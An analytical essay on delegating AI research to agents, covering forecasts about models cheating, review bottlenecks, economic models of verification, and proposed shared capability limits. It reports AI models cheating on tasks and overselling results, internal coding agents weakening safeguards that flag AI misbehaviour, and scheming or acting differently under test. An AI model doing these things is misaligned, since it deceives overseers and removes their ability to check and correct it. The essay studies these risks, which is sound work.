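In April, Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that the behaviour he described would be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that it would almost disappear. Eight months later, the first forecast looks likely to come true, but the second doesn't yet. Cheating in less than 5% of runs would be a large improvement on what he described, but Gray Swan's scenarios differ from his tasks, and its figures don't include the models he used. In peralice's small experiment, Fable 5.2 cheated less often than its predecessor, but still did so in about a third of runs.

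His third forecast matters most for the gate. He thought it very likely that similar behaviour would persist on tasks that are very difficult to check, where experts often disagree and checking the work takes almost as much effort as doing it. Gray Swan can count only the cheating it recognises, so a low score is weak evidence about such tasks. Epoch's graders could at least judge the work they were given. Evidence about the third forecast may therefore remain scarce even if the forecast is right.

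### Rivals, reviewers and customers

Many of the people delegating this work know about the risks. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI described how AI was speeding up its research around the time its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown by companies and mandatory safety rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also called for coordination to slow the most advanced development.

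Companies continue partly because their rivals might not wait. Suppose two companies each have a new model ready, and a proper check takes three months. If both check, neither falls behind, but if only one does, it loses three months and the other's unchecked model is released anyway. Anthropic makes this argument in a paper on AI that helps to build itself. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the company says a pause by one developer would simply change who leads. The argument is only partly convincing, since one unchecked model is still better than two, but it explains why a company might want a rule that it won't follow alone.

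Another source of pressure is that agents produce more than people can review. Human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, which calls this a textbook example of Amdahl's law. If a fraction p of a job becomes k times faster and the rest doesn't change, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

Suppose a programmer spends 80% of the time writing code and 20% having it reviewed. If AI makes the writing ten times faster, the job becomes only about 3.6 times faster, and review takes 71% of the total time. Even if writing took no time, the job would be only five times faster. The easiest way to speed up the job further is then to cut review.

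Researchers would resist giving up the agents. In OpenAI's survey, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff to keep them. The question was hypothetical, but the answers suggest that a manager who banned agents from some kind of research would have to justify a large loss. OpenAI reported in October, according to EconoTimes, that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI. An agent with access to a company's code can therefore reduce checking even if no manager decides to.

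Customers may also refuse limits. Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that it wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. An appeals court upheld the designation by 2–1 in September 2026, and The Next Web reported in October that Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the majority accepted the government's view that Anthropic's influence over its own models was a security risk. A court in California had ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation.

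The dispute was about permitted uses, and only indirectly about whether anyone could check the model's safety. But to apply the evaluability gate to autonomous weapons, a supplier would have to refuse its customer, and other suppliers have probably noticed that this customer treated a supplier's limits as grounds for excluding it.

### Why a sensible worker might not check

Inside a company, individual employees usually decide how carefully to check an agent's work. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model this choice without assuming that anyone is lazy or mistaken about the AI. A worker can do a task by hand or delegate it, and can then decide how much effort to spend on checking. If the worker catches an error, the worker does the task again. The chance of success after delegating is

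p_a + (1 − p_a) × φ × p_w

where p_a is the AI's success rate, p_w is the worker's, and φ is the share of the AI's errors that the check catches.

In the paper's main example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Success is worth 14 units more than failure to the worker and 26 units more to the company, which bears only 30% of the cost of the worker's effort. Suppose doing the task by hand costs the worker 2 units of effort. Delegating without checking saves those 2 units but lowers the chance of success by 10 percentage points, so the worker gains

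2 − 0.1 × 14 = 0.6

while the company's result changes by

0.3 × 2 − 0.1 × 26 = −2.0

The worker has made a sensible choice and the company is worse off.

The worker will check the AI's work only if they are good enough at finding its errors. Suppose a check costs 1 unit. If it would catch half the AI's errors, it is worth about 1.5 units to the worker, so the worker will do it, and the company ends up about 1 unit better off than before it had AI. If it would catch only a tenth of the errors, it is worth 0.3 units, so the worker will skip it. This is a problem for work that is hard to supervise, because workers who can't find the errors have the least reason to check.

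The switch to delegation can also be sudden. A worker who is bad at checking benefits from delegating as soon as a task takes more than 1.4 units of effort by hand. If each task took 1.3 units, the worker would do them all personally, and at 1.5 units the worker would delegate them all. A better AI can therefore leave the company worse off. If the AI's success rate rises from 65% to 70%, the threshold falls from 1.4 to 0.7. A worker who needs 1 unit of effort per task then starts to delegate, and the company loses 1 unit because the AI still fails more often than the worker did.

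The model's conclusions depend on its assumptions, and Huang and colleagues don't present it as tested. They illustrate it with a doctor who read 38 chest X-ray cases. With AI, the doctor took about a third less time but matched the experts' full diagnosis in 39.5% of cases, compared with 44.7% without it. That fits the theory, but the drop in accuracy is only from 17 cases to 15, which could easily be chance.

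Companies can change these incentives by rewarding workers for checking. In the model, this makes workers check more, provided the company can observe the checking. Raising workers' own stake in success can also help, but a fixed reward affects some workers more than others. An AI company might pay researchers for errors they find in agents' work, which would be easy to measure and would make checking more attractive to those who are good at it. This would help less in research where nobody can agree on what counts as an error.

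### How many evaluations safe delegation takes

A company could also find out before deployment which work needs no human review. In *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, Cho and Sun (2026) work out how much expert effort this takes. In their setup, one AI proposes an answer and another scores it. The company releases an answer if its score is high enough, and sends the task to a person if no answer passes within a set number of attempts.

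Before the company uses the system, experts grade a sample of the answers it would release. The company then uses a statistical test to approve only combinations of passing score and number of attempts for which the evidence shows an error rate below its limit. It uses the approved combination that automates the most work. If none is approved, people do everything. This method therefore works much like the gate, but with a limit on errors instead of harm.

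The number of expert evaluations grows roughly in proportion to

1 / Δ²

where Δ is the gap between the limit and the system's true error rate. If the limit is 5%, a system that is wrong 1% of the time has a gap of 4 percentage points, and one that is wrong 4% of the time has a gap of 1 point. Both are acceptable, but the formula gives 16 times as many evaluations for the second. The 3/n rule shows why. About 60 correct answers in a row would support the 5% limit with 95% confidence. The first system would manage this 55% of the time and the second only 9% of the time.

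Cho and Sun also prove that no method can avoid this dependence on the gap. Running the AI more times shows how many answers pass its own verifier, but it can't replace experts' judgement of whether those answers are right. In a test on questions about financial reports, their method automated only 2.5% of the work at first. As experts graded more answers, this rose to 24.2%, with about 1.2% of the released answers wrong. Simpler rules that released answers with consistently high verifier scores either exceeded the 5% limit or automated at most 1.3% of the work.

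This result is encouraging for routine work because it shows that a company can delegate more by gathering evidence first, without improving the AI. But as with tests of debate, the guarantee holds only while the AI stays the same and new tasks resemble the old ones, which is seldom true of AI research. The method also assumes that the experts' grades are correct, and this assumption fails on work that is hard to supervise.

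### Moving ahead before the checks exist

There is still a serious case for delegating some work that nobody can check well, because safety research needs a lot of labour and agents can supply it. At OpenAI, work on safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September, more in absolute terms than in any other research area it tracked. OpenAI attributes the increase to new hires, transfers and the aftermath of the Hugging Face incident, so it isn't evidence that agents caused the growth, but agents could make the people doing this work more productive.

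Some work also becomes easier to check with time, as with Griffin's example of a company culture document. The gate already lets a company act on an agent's strategy memo and see months later whether the memo's predictions came true, provided that the company can still reverse the decision.

Greenblatt's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, published by Redwood Research, goes further. He expects that avoiding reliance on AI will become steadily less competitive and feasible, and that people will eventually be unable to control sufficiently capable systems. One of the main strategies would then be to let AI systems do virtually all the work of making their successors safe, managing other dangers and deciding what to do next. He thinks this is probably the best option if there is a great rush and no way to get more time.

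He would do it with systems only slightly above the minimum ability needed, because weaker systems are easier to oversee and less likely to scheme. He hopes that the first systems, if aligned and wise enough, will make the next ones better, so the first need not be perfect. If they get a good start and perhaps a month's lead over other dangers, he puts their chance of managing the risks at over 90%, though he adds a question mark to the figure.

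That figure leaves out much of the difficulty because it assumes that the first systems are good enough to trust, and most of the post sets aside scheming and the possibility that models behave differently in tests. A company that had solved those problems would be close to having the safe check that the gate requires. Greenblatt also writes in his other post that models do worst on the kind of open-ended work he would need them to do well. He says that deferring in a rush poses huge risks and that buying more time would be far better.

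His argument identifies a real weakness in the gate. If one developer applies it and falls behind, the most important decisions may pass to another developer's less trustworthy AI. The choice would then be between two dangerous options, and forbidding one doesn't make the other safer. But every company can say this about its rivals, and the argument would justify nearly any risk if a company could decide for itself that it had no time. The argument is much stronger after an honest attempt to get everyone to slow down has failed.

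### Shared limits

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

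A shared limit would directly address the fear that rivals won't wait, since everyone would stop at the same point. It needs a measure of ability that everyone can use, and Pachocki has suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually come next in a text the probabilities p₁ to p_N, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

For two words with probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, the same as if the model had chosen at random from four equally likely words each time. Lower perplexity is better. Perplexity takes little computation and, unlike many benchmarks, doesn't stop being useful because models get full marks.

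Four days later, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's figures on this measure and offered to collaborate. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), he argued that perplexity does not measure much of what makes models capable, that it is easy to game, and that a limit based on it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. A developer could make a model much more capable without reaching the limit by rewarding it for completing tasks instead of improving its predictions of text.

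The last objection is especially serious because Greenblatt blames the overselling and cheating on badly designed rewards for hard-to-check tasks. A limit on perplexity might therefore encourage more of the training that makes models look successful when they aren't. Combining several measures would help, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

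Developers would also need to know that others were keeping to the agreement. Anthropic proposes a verifiable way to slow or pause development at several companies in several countries, and The Decoder quotes it saying "it would be good for the world to have the option". Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, which would reveal more than a perplexity score. But METR's experience suggests that companies may redact the most informative evidence to protect their secrets, in which case rivals would have to trust an evaluator's conclusion without seeing much of the reasoning behind it.

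A limit on a model's ability, unlike a gate on its tasks, would still allow a company to let agents do research that nobody reviews. It also wouldn't change a worker's reasons for skipping a check. Anthropic's figures for how much research Claude leads and how many transcripts people read are closer to the information needed for a gate. Developers could agree, for example, that no agent may change a safety monitor without a person's approval. This rule would be narrower than a limit on ability and easier to verify, and developers could adopt it without waiting for a better measure of ability.
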